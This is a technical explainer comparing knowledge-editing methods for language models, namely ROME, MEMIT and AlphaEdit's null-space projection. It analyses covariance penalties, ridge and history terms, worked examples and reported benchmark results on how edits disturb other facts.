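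Meng and colleagues chose to spread the edit because earlier work had found that smaller parameter changes made edits more robust. When they varied the number of layers, using more of them improved efficacy, generalization and specificity together. The interference formula suggests one reason. If each of six layers writes a sixth of the change, a museum receives about a sixth of δ multiplied by its ratio in each layer. Its total disturbance is then roughly δ times the average ratio. A museum whose key overlaps strongly with the Space Needle's in one layer, with a ratio of 0.6, and not at all in the other five would receive a tenth of δ instead of three fifths. Spreading therefore guards against an unlucky overlap in one layer, but it doesn't help a museum whose key is close to the Space Needle's in all six. (This estimate ignores the way later layers react to changes in earlier ones.)

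Spreading edits across layers is also separate from the choice between exact and approximate insertion, and Gupta and colleagues argue that researchers should compare the two insertion objectives without spreading. Editing a single layer was enough for batches of up to 1,024 edits in GPT-2 XL, 256 in Llama-2-7B and 4,096 in GPT-J. With larger batches, editing several layers worked better in the two GPT models but not in Llama-2-7B.

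### How much text does C need?

For ROME, Meng and colleagues ran randomly chosen Wikipedia articles through the model and saved the key at every token, not only at the ends of names, until they had 100,000 keys. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) reports 44 million tokens for MEMIT and says the computation usually takes tens of hours. That total is consistent with MEMIT's 100,000 Wikitext samples if each sample is a passage of about 440 tokens. But the ROME paper explicitly counts individual keys, and at 440 tokens per article, 100,000 keys would cover only about 230 articles.

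The mathematical minimum is far lower. ROME needs 6,400 linearly independent keys to make C invertible in GPT-2 XL. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* calculates that MEMIT needs only 6,399 for a single edit, since the edited key can supply the last direction.

A sample that small would protect other text very poorly, however. Some directions would look unused only because the sample happened to miss them, and C⁻¹ would steer the update straight into them. A standard result from regression gives a sense of the scale. If keys were independent and normally distributed, the expected average squared disturbance on new text would exceed the best achievable value by a factor of

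(n − 1) / (n − d)

for n sampled keys with d entries each. In GPT-2 XL this factor is 65 with 6,500 keys, 1.07 with 100,000 and practically 1 with 44 million. Real keys need a larger sample than this suggests, because tokens from the same article resemble one another.

The protection also depends on the source of the sampled text. The minimum-disturbance result holds for the sampled keys, and for other inputs only to the extent that their keys are similarly distributed. A covariance estimated from English Wikipedia may contain little information about directions that the model uses mainly for program code or Turkish.

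*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) offers indirect evidence on how closely the sample has to match. Park and Jo applied MEMIT to models that generate text by filling in masked words. In these models, masks after the subject can change its key, so they read the edit keys from prompts with masks at the end. They appear to have left the covariance as in the original method. After 500 edits to one such model, LLaDA, specificity was 0.19, compared with 0.18 before. Any mismatch did no visible harm, but harm would be hard to detect because a score of 0.18 has little room to fall.

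### What an average over text leaves exposed

C weights keys by how often they occur. If the key for a small museum accounts for one token in a million, it contributes a millionth of the average, and a sample of 100,000 tokens will probably miss it. C still gives facts about the museum some protection because the museum's key shares directions with more common keys, but it gives almost none to the part of the key that differs from them.

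The covariance can increase the disturbance to a close neighbour. Suppose half of the Space Needle's squared key length lies along a common direction and half along the rare direction for observation towers. Another tower's key has the same rare component, but its other half lies along a different common direction. The plain overlap gives a ratio of 0.5. The two keys differ only in their common components, and C⁻¹ shrinks both of these, so the ratio rises toward 1. This tower's disturbance nearly doubles, even though the average disturbance over ordinary text falls. The ratio can also exceed 1, so the edit can change the output for a key even more unusual than the Space Needle's by more than r.

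Measurements on current models fit the formula's broad prediction that interference depends on the key. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* reports how often the new object ranked above the correct answer before and after MEMIT edits to Llama-3.1-8B. On prompts about other facts that involve the edited subject, and so share its key, the rate rose from 2% to 73%. On prompts about the same relation for other subjects, it rose from 10% to 18%.

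ROME and MEMIT compute C once, before the first edit. The keys entering a layer depend on the layers below it, so C stays accurate when ROME repeatedly edits a single layer. With MEMIT, edits to layer 3 change the keys entering layers 4 to 8, so the covariances for those layers gradually go out of date. In both methods, each update minimizes the change from the current weights, not the original ones, so the minimum-disturbance result doesn't limit the total disturbance over many updates.

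The penalty based on C also measures disturbance only at the output of the edited layer, and it weights every direction equally. But a large change in one direction may have little effect on later layers, while a small change in another may lead to a different answer. In a single-layer ROME edit, every disturbance lies along r. If the output for a museum changes by a fifth of r, it moves toward "Paris", which may do more damage than a random change of the same length, even though the penalty is the same.

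## How does AlphaEdit's projection differ from a covariance penalty?

ROME and MEMIT penalize an update according to how much it changes the layer's output on keys from ordinary text. AlphaEdit uses the same matrix C, but only to sort the directions of key space into two groups. It blocks changes along directions where keys from ordinary text have large components, and treats all the remaining directions alike.

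### Building the projector

AlphaEdit first decomposes C into its eigenvectors q₁, …, q_d and their eigenvalues c₁, …, c_d, where d is the number of entries in a key. It then keeps the eigenvectors that ordinary text uses little, those with eigenvalues below a threshold τ, places them side by side as the columns of a matrix U0, and forms the projector

P = U0U0ᵀ.

Multiplying a key by P preserves its components along the kept eigenvectors and sets the others to zero. Multiplying by P again changes nothing, so PP = P. Suppose the Space Needle's key, k*, has two components, one along a direction it shares with other capitalized words and one along a direction for observation towers. If the first direction's eigenvalue is above the threshold and the second's is below it, Pk* contains only the tower component.

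Ideally, the kept directions would be the null space of C, where every sampled key has a component of exactly zero. But *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that K0K0ᵀ typically has full rank, so its null space contains only the zero vector. P would then be zero, and so would every update. AlphaEdit therefore treats small eigenvalues as zero.

The eigenvalues vary a great deal. In *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected about 40 million keys from layer 8 of Llama-3-8B and a similar number from GPT-J, then computed the singular values of K0, whose squares are proportional to the eigenvalues of C. The singular values fell off steeply, with the top 1% making up over 23% of their total. The rest formed a long tail, so the cutoff between used and unused directions is a matter of choice.

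The usual threshold is 0.02. Papers often describe the decomposition as that of K0K0ᵀ, which is a sum over the sampled keys, but the threshold makes sense only for the average, C. On a sum over 40 million keys, 0.02 would correspond to an average squared component of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which practically every direction would exceed. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that only a few dozen directions exceed the threshold in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

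### Solving for the update

AlphaEdit restricts the update to the form Δ = BP, where B can be any matrix of the same shape as W. It chooses B to minimize

‖(W + BP)K1 − V1‖² + ‖BPKp‖² + λ_R‖BP‖².

K1 and V1 hold the keys and target values of the new edits, as in MEMIT, and the columns of Kp are the keys of all earlier edits. The first term measures how far the layer's outputs for the new keys are from their target values. The second, the history term, penalizes changes to the layer's output for earlier edits, and the third is a ridge penalty on the size of the update. The objective doesn't need MEMIT's penalty on the preserved keys because, if PK0 = 0, no choice of B can change the output for those keys.

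Let R = V1 − WK1 be the residuals. Setting the derivative with respect to B to zero gives

BP(K1K1ᵀ + KpKpᵀ)P + λ_R·BP = RK1ᵀP.

Since BP is the update Δ, the solution is

Δ = RK1ᵀP (K1K1ᵀP + KpKpᵀP + λ_R·I)⁻¹.

The ridge penalty makes this inverse possible. A key in Llama-3-8B has 14,336 entries, so the matrix in the brackets needs a rank of 14,336 to have an inverse. In the tests by Suresh and Hariharan, AlphaEdit applied 2,000 edits in batches of 100. Even by the last batch, there were only 2,000 new and old keys in total, so the sum of the first two terms in the brackets had a rank of at most 2,000.

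For a single edit with no history, the formula simplifies to

Δ = r (Pk*)ᵀ / (λ_R + p), where p = k*ᵀPk*.

AlphaEdit's update has the direction u = Pk*, whereas ROME and MEMIT use C⁻¹k*. AlphaEdit writes a fraction p / (λ_R + p) of the residual, where p is the squared length of the part of the key that survives the projection. MEMIT writes a fraction s / (λ_C + s), where s = k*ᵀC⁻¹k*. Liu and colleagues express both fractions as E / (1 + E) and call E the editability of the key. E is p/λ_R for AlphaEdit and s/λ_C for MEMIT. The update writes half of the residual when E is 1 and 91% when E is 10.

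The history term is softer than the projection because it penalizes changes to old edits without forbidding them. It also can't distinguish two facts about the same subject, because they have the same key. If one edit moves the Space Needle to Paris and a later one changes its height, the history term penalizes exactly the change that the second edit requires. The fraction of that change written at that layer falls to p / (λ_R + 2p), which is always less than half. After m earlier edits to the same subject, it is less than 1/(m + 1). If AlphaEdit edits several layers, the later ones can make up some of the shortfall, but each has its own history term.

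An editor can use a history term without a projection. In *BetaEdit*, Liu and colleagues add the same sum over old keys to MEMIT by replacing λ_C·C in MEMIT's formula with λ_C·C + KpKpᵀ. Because AlphaEdit also has this term, comparing it with plain MEMIT doesn't isolate the effect of the projection.

### The guarantee and its limits

The proof that AlphaEdit preserves old outputs takes one line. If PK0 = 0, then

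(W + BP)K0 = WK0 + B(PK0) = WK0.

The projection leaves the output for every preserved key unchanged, however large B is. This holds for any number of updates, because each one adds zero to those outputs. A covariance penalty doesn't limit the total change over many updates.

This result concerns the output of one matrix. It extends to the model's predictions on a text if every token in the text has a preserved key at every edited layer. The lowest edited layer then returns the same outputs as before the edit, so the next edited layer receives the same keys, and so on up to the final prediction. If the text mentions the Space Needle, however, the edit changes the vector at "Needle". Attention can carry that change to later words, whose keys may then no longer be among the preserved ones.

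AlphaEdit's guarantee doesn't depend on where the editor reads the subject's key, although Suresh and Hariharan argue that it does. The proof doesn't involve k*, so reading the key at the wrong token could ruin the edit but couldn't change the output for K0. In their results on Gemma 2, AlphaEdit reached an efficacy of only 45.25% on CounterFact. They suspect the normalization step that follows the MLP in that model, and say it may invalidate the assumptions behind the projection. The step can distort a newly written value, but for a preserved key its input is the same as before, and so is its output.

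Their other condition is a more serious limit, because P comes from one sample of text collected before any editing. If that sample contains almost no program code, AlphaEdit will treat directions used mainly for code as free for edits. *Moir* (2026) offers an example by comparing AlphaEdit's results with covariances from two sources, WikiText and the paper's own alternative. For Llama 3 and OLMo 2, the source made little difference. For Qwen3, editing with the WikiText covariance reduced scores on mathematical word problems and Python programming to nearly zero, while the alternative kept them close to their original level. The paper tuned the threshold τ separately for each model, so a badly chosen threshold is an unlikely explanation. A sample that missed the directions used for mathematics and code would produce this pattern.

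With a threshold above zero, PK0 is no longer exactly zero and the guarantee becomes a bound. Every direction that the update can use has an eigenvalue below τ, so the average squared disturbance over the sampled keys is less than

τ‖Δ‖².

This depends on the size of the update, which the ridge penalty controls. For a single edit with no history, ‖Δ‖² equals ‖r‖²·p / (λ_R + p)². It is largest when p = λ_R, where it equals ‖r‖² / (4λ_R), so the disturbance is always less than

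τ‖r‖² / (4λ_R).

With τ = 0.02 and λ_R = 10, the root-mean-square disturbance is below 2.3% of the length of r. With λ_R = 1, the limit rises to 7.1%. So when the null space is only approximate, the ridge penalty helps protect other facts as well as making the matrix invertible.

### Choosing the threshold and the ridge strength

Liu and colleagues report in *BetaEdit* that AlphaEdit uses a threshold of τ = 0.02 and a ridge strength of λ_R = 10. Other work uses a ridge strength of 1, the value the formula implies if the ridge term has no coefficient. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) tried both ridge strengths in AlphaEdit's official code, with the threshold fixed at 0.02. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raising λ_R from 1 to 10 lowered one zsRE score from 86.55 to 64.95 in one test condition and raised it from 37.20 to 66.72 in another. On a second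 dataset, the score fell from 64.96 to 44.93 in the first condition and rose from 0 to 19.79 in the second. A stronger ridge penalty makes each edit less complete but also does less damage, so the better value depends on whether incomplete edits or damage is the bigger problem.

Neither value should carry over automatically to another model, because λ_R and τ depend on the scale of the keys. If one model's keys were ten times as long as another's, p and every eigenvalue of C would be a hundred times as large. A ridge strength of 10 would then restrain edits only as much as 0.1 does in the other model, and many more directions would exceed a threshold of 0.02. MEMIT avoids this problem because the increases in k* and C cancel, leaving s unchanged, so λ_C has the same meaning in every model.

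The settings in *SCAN* (2026), which compares several editors, fit this difference:

| Model | MEMIT's λ_C | AlphaEdit's τ | AlphaEdit's λ_R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15,000 | 0.02 | 10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15,000 | 0.02 | 100 |
| Gemma2-2B | 15,000 | 0.02 | 500 |

Qwen3 and Gemma 2 need a stronger ridge penalty, possibly because their keys are longer, although the models differ in other ways too. If key length is the reason, using the same threshold τ for all three models is questionable, because it would remove a different share of directions in each.

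### The penalty on each direction

For a single edit with no history, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit minimize an expression of the form

‖Δk* − r‖² + Σᵢ wᵢ‖Δqᵢ‖².

Here Δqᵢ is the change in the layer's output for a key of length one along the eigenvector qᵢ, and wᵢ is the penalty on that change. The methods differ only in how they set wᵢ:

- In MEMIT, wᵢ = λ_C·cᵢ.
- In AlphaEdit, wᵢ = λ_R if cᵢ is below τ, and wᵢ is infinite otherwise.

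AlphaEdit's projection is equivalent to an infinite penalty on certain directions. Liu and colleagues start with an ordinary penalty on those directions and let its weight grow without limit. In the limit, the update has no component along them and solves the original problem in the rest of the space. This lets us compare the projection with MEMIT's penalty direction by direction.

The table uses the Llama-3.1-8B settings listed in *SCAN*.

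| Eigenvalue of the direction | MEMIT's penalty | AlphaEdit's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 | infinite |
| 0.021 | 315 | infinite |
| 0.019 | 285 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 1.5 | 10 |

MEMIT's penalty is proportional to the eigenvalue, so it is nearly the same at 0.019 and 0.021, while AlphaEdit's jumps from 10 to infinity at the threshold between them. Just below the threshold, AlphaEdit's penalty is about 1/30 of MEMIT's. The two are equal at an eigenvalue of about 0.00067, and AlphaEdit's is larger for rarer directions. If λ_R is 1 instead of 10, the penalties are equal at 0.000067, and AlphaEdit's is about 1/300 of MEMIT's just below the threshold.

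AlphaEdit's flat penalty has an advantage in the rarest directions. MEMIT's penalty is close to zero in directions that the sample happened to miss, which steers updates toward them. AlphaEdit's ridge penalty is the same however small the estimated eigenvalue, so its updates don't favor those directions.

AlphaEdit's disadvantage appears in directions whose eigenvalues are just below the threshold. Suppose that k* has equal components along two kept directions, with eigenvalues of 0.019 and 0.0001, and none elsewhere. AlphaEdit uses both equally, although a change along the first causes 190 times as much average squared disturbance in ordinary text as an equal change along the second. ROME and MEMIT put nearly all of the update in the second. When the methods change the output for k* by the same amount, AlphaEdit's average squared disturbance is 48 times that of ROME and MEMIT.

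### An example in two dimensions

Suppose that keys have only two entries and the layer's output is a single number. Let

C = diag(100, 1), k* = (1, 1), r = 1.

Sampled keys have an average squared component of 100 along the first direction and 1 along the second. The update is a row of two numbers, Δ = (a, b). It writes a + b of the edit, and its average squared disturbance to the outputs for sampled keys is 100a² + b².

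The **smallest update** Δ that writes the whole edit is (0.5, 0.5). It doesn't depend on C, and its disturbance is 25 + 0.25 = 25.25.

For ROME, C⁻¹k* = (0.01, 1) and s = 1.01, so Δ = C⁻¹k*/s = (0.0099, 0.9901). The disturbance is 1/s = 0.990. ROME makes the same edit with about a twenty-fifth of the disturbance.

**MEMIT with λ_C = 0.1** writes 1.01/1.11, or 91.0%, of the edit. Multiplying ROME's update by that fraction gives Δ = (0.0090, 0.9009), with a disturbance of 0.820.

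With any threshold between 1 and 100, AlphaEdit removes the first direction, so P = diag(0, 1), Pk* = (0, 1) and p = 1. With λ_R = 0.1, the update is (0, 1/1.1) = (0, 0.9091), which writes 90.9% of the edit and has a disturbance of 0.826.

The MEMIT and AlphaEdit updates are so similar because their penalties differ only in the first direction, where MEMIT's is 0.1 × 100 = 10 and AlphaEdit's is infinite. Both penalties are 0.1 in the second direction.

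The example also shows why AlphaEdit includes P in the minimization. If it computed the smallest update first and projected it afterwards, (0.5, 0.5) would become (0, 0.5) and write only half the edit. Because P is in the objective, the minimization makes the second component larger to make up for the loss of the first.

An average doesn't show how much the edit disturbs each input, so we add three inputs whose outputs should stay the same. A comma has the key (10, 0), which lies entirely along the common direction. A museum has the key (1, 0.1), so it shares the Space Needle's common component but little of its rare one. Another observation tower has the key (0, 1). The table gives the change in each one's output as a fraction of r.

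| Update | Edit written | Comma | Museum | Other tower | Average squared disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 1.000 | 5.000 | 0.550 | 0.500 | 25.250 |
| ROME | 1.000 | 0.099 | 0.109 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| MEMIT | 0.910 | 0.090 | 0.099 | 0.901 | 0.820 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.909 | 0.000 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.826 |

AlphaEdit protects the comma completely. It protects the museum well, because most of its overlap with the Space Needle lay in the direction the projection removed. ROME and MEMIT protect both nearly as well.

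None of the three methods protects the other tower, whose output changes by almost as much as the Space Needle's. AlphaEdit's projection does not remove the direction the two towers share, so only the ridge penalty reduces the change to the other tower, and it shrinks the intended edit by the same factor. The smallest update disturbs the other tower much less because it writes half of the edit along the common direction, which disturbs the comma's output instead.

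### What projection gains and what it costs

Projection can't cause less average disturbance than the covariance solution when both write the same amount of the edit. For a single edit, this follows from ROME's minimum-disturbance result. Scaling ROME's update down to write 90.9% of the example edit gives a disturbance of 0.818, compared with AlphaEdit's 0.826. The difference is only 1% here because the key's rare component accounts for almost all of the edit in both methods. It can be much larger, as the case of the two kept directions shows.

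But the average may be the wrong thing to minimize. Common directions affect nearly every word the model processes, and squaring a small change there might understate its harm, especially if the change happens repeatedly. Suppose an editor makes a hundred edits like the one in the example, all with the same residual. MEMIT's changes to the comma's output would add up to 9 times r. If the residuals pointed in unrelated directions, the total would typically be about 0.9 times the length of one residual. With AlphaEdit, the total would be zero in either case. Changes to the other tower's output would accumulate under both methods unless a history term or some other mechanism prevented it.

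The best argument for a hard projection is that it prevents edits from accumulating damage in the directions that ordinary text uses most, which a penalty on each separate update does not. This protection may be incomplete, because common directions may not lie entirely above the threshold and P may come from unrepresentative text.

How much the projection hinders the edit depends on how much of k* it removes. Suppose the key in the example were (10, 0.1), which lies mostly along the common direction. Then s would still be 10²/100 + 0.1²/1 = 1.01, and MEMIT would still write 91% of the edit. For AlphaEdit, p would fall from 1 to 0.01, and the fraction written would drop to 9%. Without the ridge penalty, AlphaEdit could write the edit in full, but the update would have to be (0, 10). The other tower's output would then change by ten times r, and the average squared disturbance would be 100,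 compared with 0.990 for ROME.

Lowering τ removes more directions, which makes this problem more common. When Yang and colleagues lowered it for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, specificity improved, but efficacy and generalization fell sharply. They conclude that the removed directions also carry information that the model needs for the edit. Some of the directions that help identify the Space Needle also appear in the keys of other text, so a stricter projection protects that text partly by preventing the edit.

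## What does the protecting in AlphaEdit?

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the projection improves earlier editors by 36.7% on average and takes one extra line of code. In the main experiment, each editor made 2,000 edits in batches of 100. After these edits, on CounterFact with Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit scored 98.90 for efficacy and 67.88 for specificity, while MEMIT scored 65.65 and 51.56. On GPT-J, both editors wrote nearly all the new facts, but AlphaEdit's specificity was 75.48 and MEMIT's was 63.64.

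AlphaEdit's ridge penalty and history term could also explain these results. In *BetaEdit*, Liu and colleagues measured how much interference gets past the projection and what the history term contributes. In *FisherEdit*, Yang and colleagues ran AlphaEdit with the projection switched off. Each group proposes a replacement for AlphaEdit and so has a reason to look for its weaknesses. Their claims therefore need as much checking as those of Fang and colleagues.

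### What gets through the approximate null space

Fang and colleagues give a threshold τ of 0.01, but *FedAlphaEdit* (Sugawara and Okada, 2026) reports that the released code uses 0.02. With either value, the null space is only approximate, so an edit can still change outputs that should stay fixed.

Liu and colleagues measured this leakage as ‖ΔK0‖, the square root of the summed squared changes in the layer's output over all the preserved keys, where Δ is the sum of all updates so far. They made 2,000 successive CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B and plotted the leakage. In the plots, "AlphaEdit" is the version without the history term, and "AlphaEdit-H" is the version with it, which Fang and colleagues published for sequential editing. The leakage kept growing in both versions and often exceeded MEMIT's.

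This result is unsurprising because AlphaEdit penalizes changes much less than MEMIT does in directions just below the threshold. AlphaEdit's average squared disturbance is at most τ‖Δ‖², and this limit also applies to the sum of all updates because each one is projected by the same P. With τ = 0.02, the root-mean-square disturbance can reach 0.14 times the size of the total change to W. The projection limits the disturbance only relative to the size of that change, so something else has to keep the change small.

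Liu and colleagues also argue that leakage explains why null-space editors eventually ruin the model, but their evidence for this is weaker. AlphaEdit-H leaks as well, yet its history term greatly improved both efficacy and general knowledge over the same 2,000 edits. Total leakage also doesn't show which directions changed. AlphaEdit's leakage is entirely along directions that ordinary text uses little, while MEMIT's includes common ones, so the two methods could leak the same amount but damage the model to different degrees. Sugawara and Okada avoid unnormalized leakage as a measure because it mostly reflects the size of the update. The leakage measurements do show that AlphaEdit does not achieve its promised exact preservation in practice.

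### A projector close to the identity

Yang and colleagues found that P was almost the identity matrix in the edited layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, with diagonal entries close to one and the rest close to zero. In Llama, P removes only a few dozen of 14,336 directions. If it removed 50, its diagonal entries would average 0.997. Yang and colleagues infer that the projection leaves most update directions unchanged and so has little effect.

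But this argument counts directions and doesn't account for how much the edits use them. The few directions that P removes are the ones ordinary text uses most, and they could hold a third of the squared length of the Space Needle's key. P would then remove that third, even though it leaves almost every direction unchanged, as the identity does.

Results from GPT-2 XL suggest that the directions AlphaEdit removes from an update matter. Sugawara and Okada measured how much of MEMIT's update lies in these directions, as part of a study of how several institutions could merge their edits into one model without sharing them. For 5,000 CounterFact edits, that part had 26.6% of the whole update's norm, or about 7% of its squared norm, even though MEMIT's penalty is highest in these directions.

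They then deleted this part from merged MEMIT updates. Specificity rose from 64.34 to 71.90, and efficacy fell from 90.75 to 82.45. A small part of the matrix had carried a substantial share of both the edits and the interference. (GPT-2 XL may have more directions above the threshold than Llama does, so the size of the effect need not carry over.)

Yang and colleagues raised specificity by lowering τ, which makes the projector remove more. This doesn't show that the default projector removes too little, because the edits also became much weaker, and weaker edits disturb neighbouring facts less whatever directions they use. In an extreme case, Sugawara and Okada split the 5,000 edits into ten groups, computed an AlphaEdit update for each, and averaged the ten updates, which shrank every one to a tenth of its size. Compared with using AlphaEdit on all the facts together, this raised specificity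 from 64.43 to 77.16 but cut efficacy from 97.08 to 31.23.

The τ sweep therefore doesn't show that the additional directions held other facts. A better test would compare specificity after adjusting the ridge strength so that efficacy was the same at every threshold.

### Editing without the projection

Yang and colleagues also compared AlphaEdit with a version that has the same ridge strength but no projector. The two had nearly the same efficacy, generalization and specificity over most of the range of ridge strengths. They conclude that AlphaEdit's protection comes mainly from regularization and that the projection contributes little.

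Their tables allow a more exact comparison at one ridge strength, λ_R = 0.001. They report scores at that strength for AlphaEdit and for their own editor with every parameter weighted equally. Equal weights turn their objective into AlphaEdit's with P replaced by the identity, leaving the history term and the ridge penalty unchanged. According to the stated settings, both tests also make 975 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in batches of 100, edit the same five layers and use the same search for target values.

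| λ_R = 0.001 | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, with P | 99.90 | 90.77 | 74.95 |
| Uniform penalty, without P | 99.90 | 91.02 | 72.22 |

Specificity is 2.73 points higher with P than without it. Efficacy is identical and generalization differs by only a quarter of a point, so weaker edits can't explain the higher specificity.

Chance might account for some of the gap, since each row reports a single run. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the order of the edits three times, AlphaEdit's specificity had a standard deviation of only 0.30. However, their own editor's specificity fell 1.77 points, from 75.68 in the dataset's order to an average of 73.91 after shuffling. The two rows in the table appear to share the dataset's order, so order is unlikely to have caused the gap, but it could still affect the gap's size. P probably makes a small but real contribution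 in this setting. A gap of this size could easily look like an overlap on a plot that also shows models collapsing.

The effect may be small partly because the history term already limits much of the change that P would remove. Without P, AlphaEdit builds its update entirely from the keys of new and earlier edits. If none of these keys has a component along some direction, the update has none either, so P has nothing to remove there. P can only matter along common directions that the subjects' keys share, and the history term penalizes changes along those directions more with every edit. Suppose each subject's key has a component of 0.5 along one such direction. After 900 edits, the history term adds a penalty of 900 × 0.5² = 225 there, compared with a ridge penalty of 0.001.

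The ablation therefore measures what P adds to an editor that already has a history term. P might be more useful for a single large batch, where there is no history yet.

P brings a small gain but takes hours to compute. Collecting the keys and decomposing C took Yang and colleagues 10.8 hours on one GPU, whereas 100 edits took just over three minutes. The ridge penalty and history term don't need this preparation.

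### What the ridge penalty prevents

Yang and colleagues kept the projection in place and varied the ridge strength on Llama from 10⁻⁵ to 10. At the weakest setting, the edits failed and the model's scores collapsed, while at the strongest, all three scores were high. The size of the updates explains the difference. At 10⁻⁵, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude as editing went on. At 10⁻⁴, their size had large spikes but no longer grew steadily, and from 10⁻³ upwards it stayed bounded.

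A short calculation shows why the ridge has this effect. If R holds a batch's residuals, AlphaEdit's update always satisfies

‖Δ‖ ≤ ‖R‖ / (2√λ_R).

This limit applies whether or not the update uses P or a history term. The update can be at most 158 times the size of the residuals at λ_R = 10⁻⁵, 16 times at 10⁻³, and 0.16 times at 10.

Updates approach the limit when an editor has to produce different outputs from almost identical keys. P doesn't prevent this, because the small difference between two such keys may lie entirely in directions that P keeps. A large update probably also makes the next one larger, because it damages the outputs for many other keys and so leaves the next batch with larger residuals to correct.

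Once the ridge is strong enough to prevent this, its exact strength matters much less. Yang and colleagues report AlphaEdit's specificity on CounterFact at four strengths:

| λ_R | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.25 | 66.36 | 72.76 |
| 0.1 | 74.17 | 66.38 | 72.87 |
| 0.01 | 74.56 | 66.19 | 72.95 |
| 0.001 | 74.95 | 62.55 | 73.08 |

Weakening the ridge lowers specificity only in Qwen, and there only at the weakest setting. In Llama and Olmo, specificity rises slightly. This suggests that the ridge isn't what protects neighbouring facts, because if it were, specificity should fall as the ridge gets weaker. The rise might occur because a weaker ridge leaves the history term relatively stronger, but the experiment doesn't test that.

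Yang and colleagues write that these changes in λ_R move AlphaEdit's average score by at most 0.81 points. This is true for Llama, but their figures for Qwen range from 75.76 to 77.32, a spread of 1.56 points. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* reports big differences between strengths of 1 and 10, so larger effects are possible in other settings.

These numbers support only part of the claim that regularization, not projection, provides the protection. The ridge prevents collapse, and the projection doesn't. But among settings that avoid collapse, a thousandfold change in the ridge moved Llama's specificity by only 1.70 points, while the versions with and without P differed by 2.73 points.

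### The history term over long runs

The history term has the largest measured effect of the three. Liu and colleagues made CounterFact edits one at a time, with and without it. They appear to have used the editor they propose, since the scores with history after 300 edits match those they report for it. The runs without history therefore still had that editor's projection, ridge penalty and covariance penalty. Efficacy is the percentage of edits for which the new answer is the model's top prediction, which is stricter than the usual CounterFact comparison of two answers.

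| Edits | History term | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-4B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | No | 79.7 | 82.4 | 96.0 |
| 300 | Yes | 96.8 | 98.0 | 98.8 |
| 2,000 | No | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2,000 | Yes | 95.6 | 97.1 | 98.0 |

After 2,000 edits without the history term, Llama also did much worse on other tasks. It scored 10.0 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, compared with 59.8 with the term.

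A penalty on changing old edits understandably helps those edits survive, but its effect on MMLU is less obvious because the history term contains no keys from exam questions. Liu and colleagues explain the effect with a theorem that compares MEMIT with a version that includes the keys of all earlier edits. They state that after two or more edits, the total change to the weights, ‖ΣΔₜ‖, is smaller when those keys are included.

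The theorem assumes that the updates are non-conflicting, meaning that ⟨Δₛ, Δₜ⟩ ≥ 0 for every pair. This inner product multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. It is positive when two updates push the weights in broadly the same direction and negative when one partly undoes the other. It matters because

‖Σₜ Δₜ‖² = Σₜ ‖Δₜ‖² + 2 Σₛ﹤ₜ ⟨Δₛ, Δₜ⟩.

With thousands of edits, the second sum has millions of terms, so even slight agreement between updates can add up to a very large total change. The history term steers each new update away from the keys of earlier ones. According to the proof sketch, this reduces the inner products and therefore the total. If none of the keys overlap, as measured with C⁻¹, both versions make the same updates and the totals are equal, so the theorem's strict inequality requires some overlap.

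The non-conflict assumption can also exclude edits that don't contradict each other. Suppose two different subjects have the keys (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the layer has two outputs. The first edit should raise only the first output for the first subject, by 1, and the second edit should raise only the second output for the second subject, by 1. Because the keys overlap, the first edit also raises the first output for the second subject by 0.8, and the second edit has to undo that. In the version without history, the two updates therefore conflict, with an inner product of −0.64. The table compares two editors that write each new fact exactly. One makes the smallest possible update each time, and the other makes the smallest update that leaves the earlier edit unchanged.

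| | Size of total change | First subject's outputs change by | Second subject's outputs change by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | – | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Without history | 1.17 | (0.36, 0.80) | (0, 1) |
| With history | 2.36 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

The history term preserves the first edit perfectly in this example but doubles the total change to the weights. A history term can therefore make the total change larger as well as smaller. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its assumption fails here. The overlap of 0.8 is extreme, and a smaller overlap would increase the total change less.

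Liu and colleagues tracked the total change over 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B. It was smaller with the history term throughout, and the gap widened as edits accumulated.

They also name two cases in which conflicts are likely. One is several edits to the same subject, which is rare in CounterFact and zsRE because most edits there have their own subject. The other is reading the key at the last token of the prompt instead of at the end of the subject's name. The last token is often a common word such as "is", so the keys of unrelated edits become very similar. When Liu and colleagues tried this on Llama, efficacy was only 54.7 after 300 edits, even with the history term, and zero after 2,000.

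### Is it the history or just a stronger penalty?

A history term also adds to the total penalty on each update, and any added penalty tends to make updates smaller. Liu and colleagues tested whether this could explain the term's effect by using variants of MEMIT that have no history. One doubled the covariance weight λ_C from 15,000 to 30,000. Another replaced the keys of earlier edits with the same number of keys from randomly chosen subjects. A third used RECT, which sets the small entries of each update to zero.

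All of them slowed the growth of the total change somewhat, but they made the edits noticeably less successful. The formula predicts this for the doubled covariance weight. If the edited key has s = 150,000, doubling λ_C cuts the share of the edit that MEMIT writes from 91% to 83%, whether or not the edit overlaps with an earlier one. A history term, by contrast, reduces an edit mainly where it overlaps with earlier ones.

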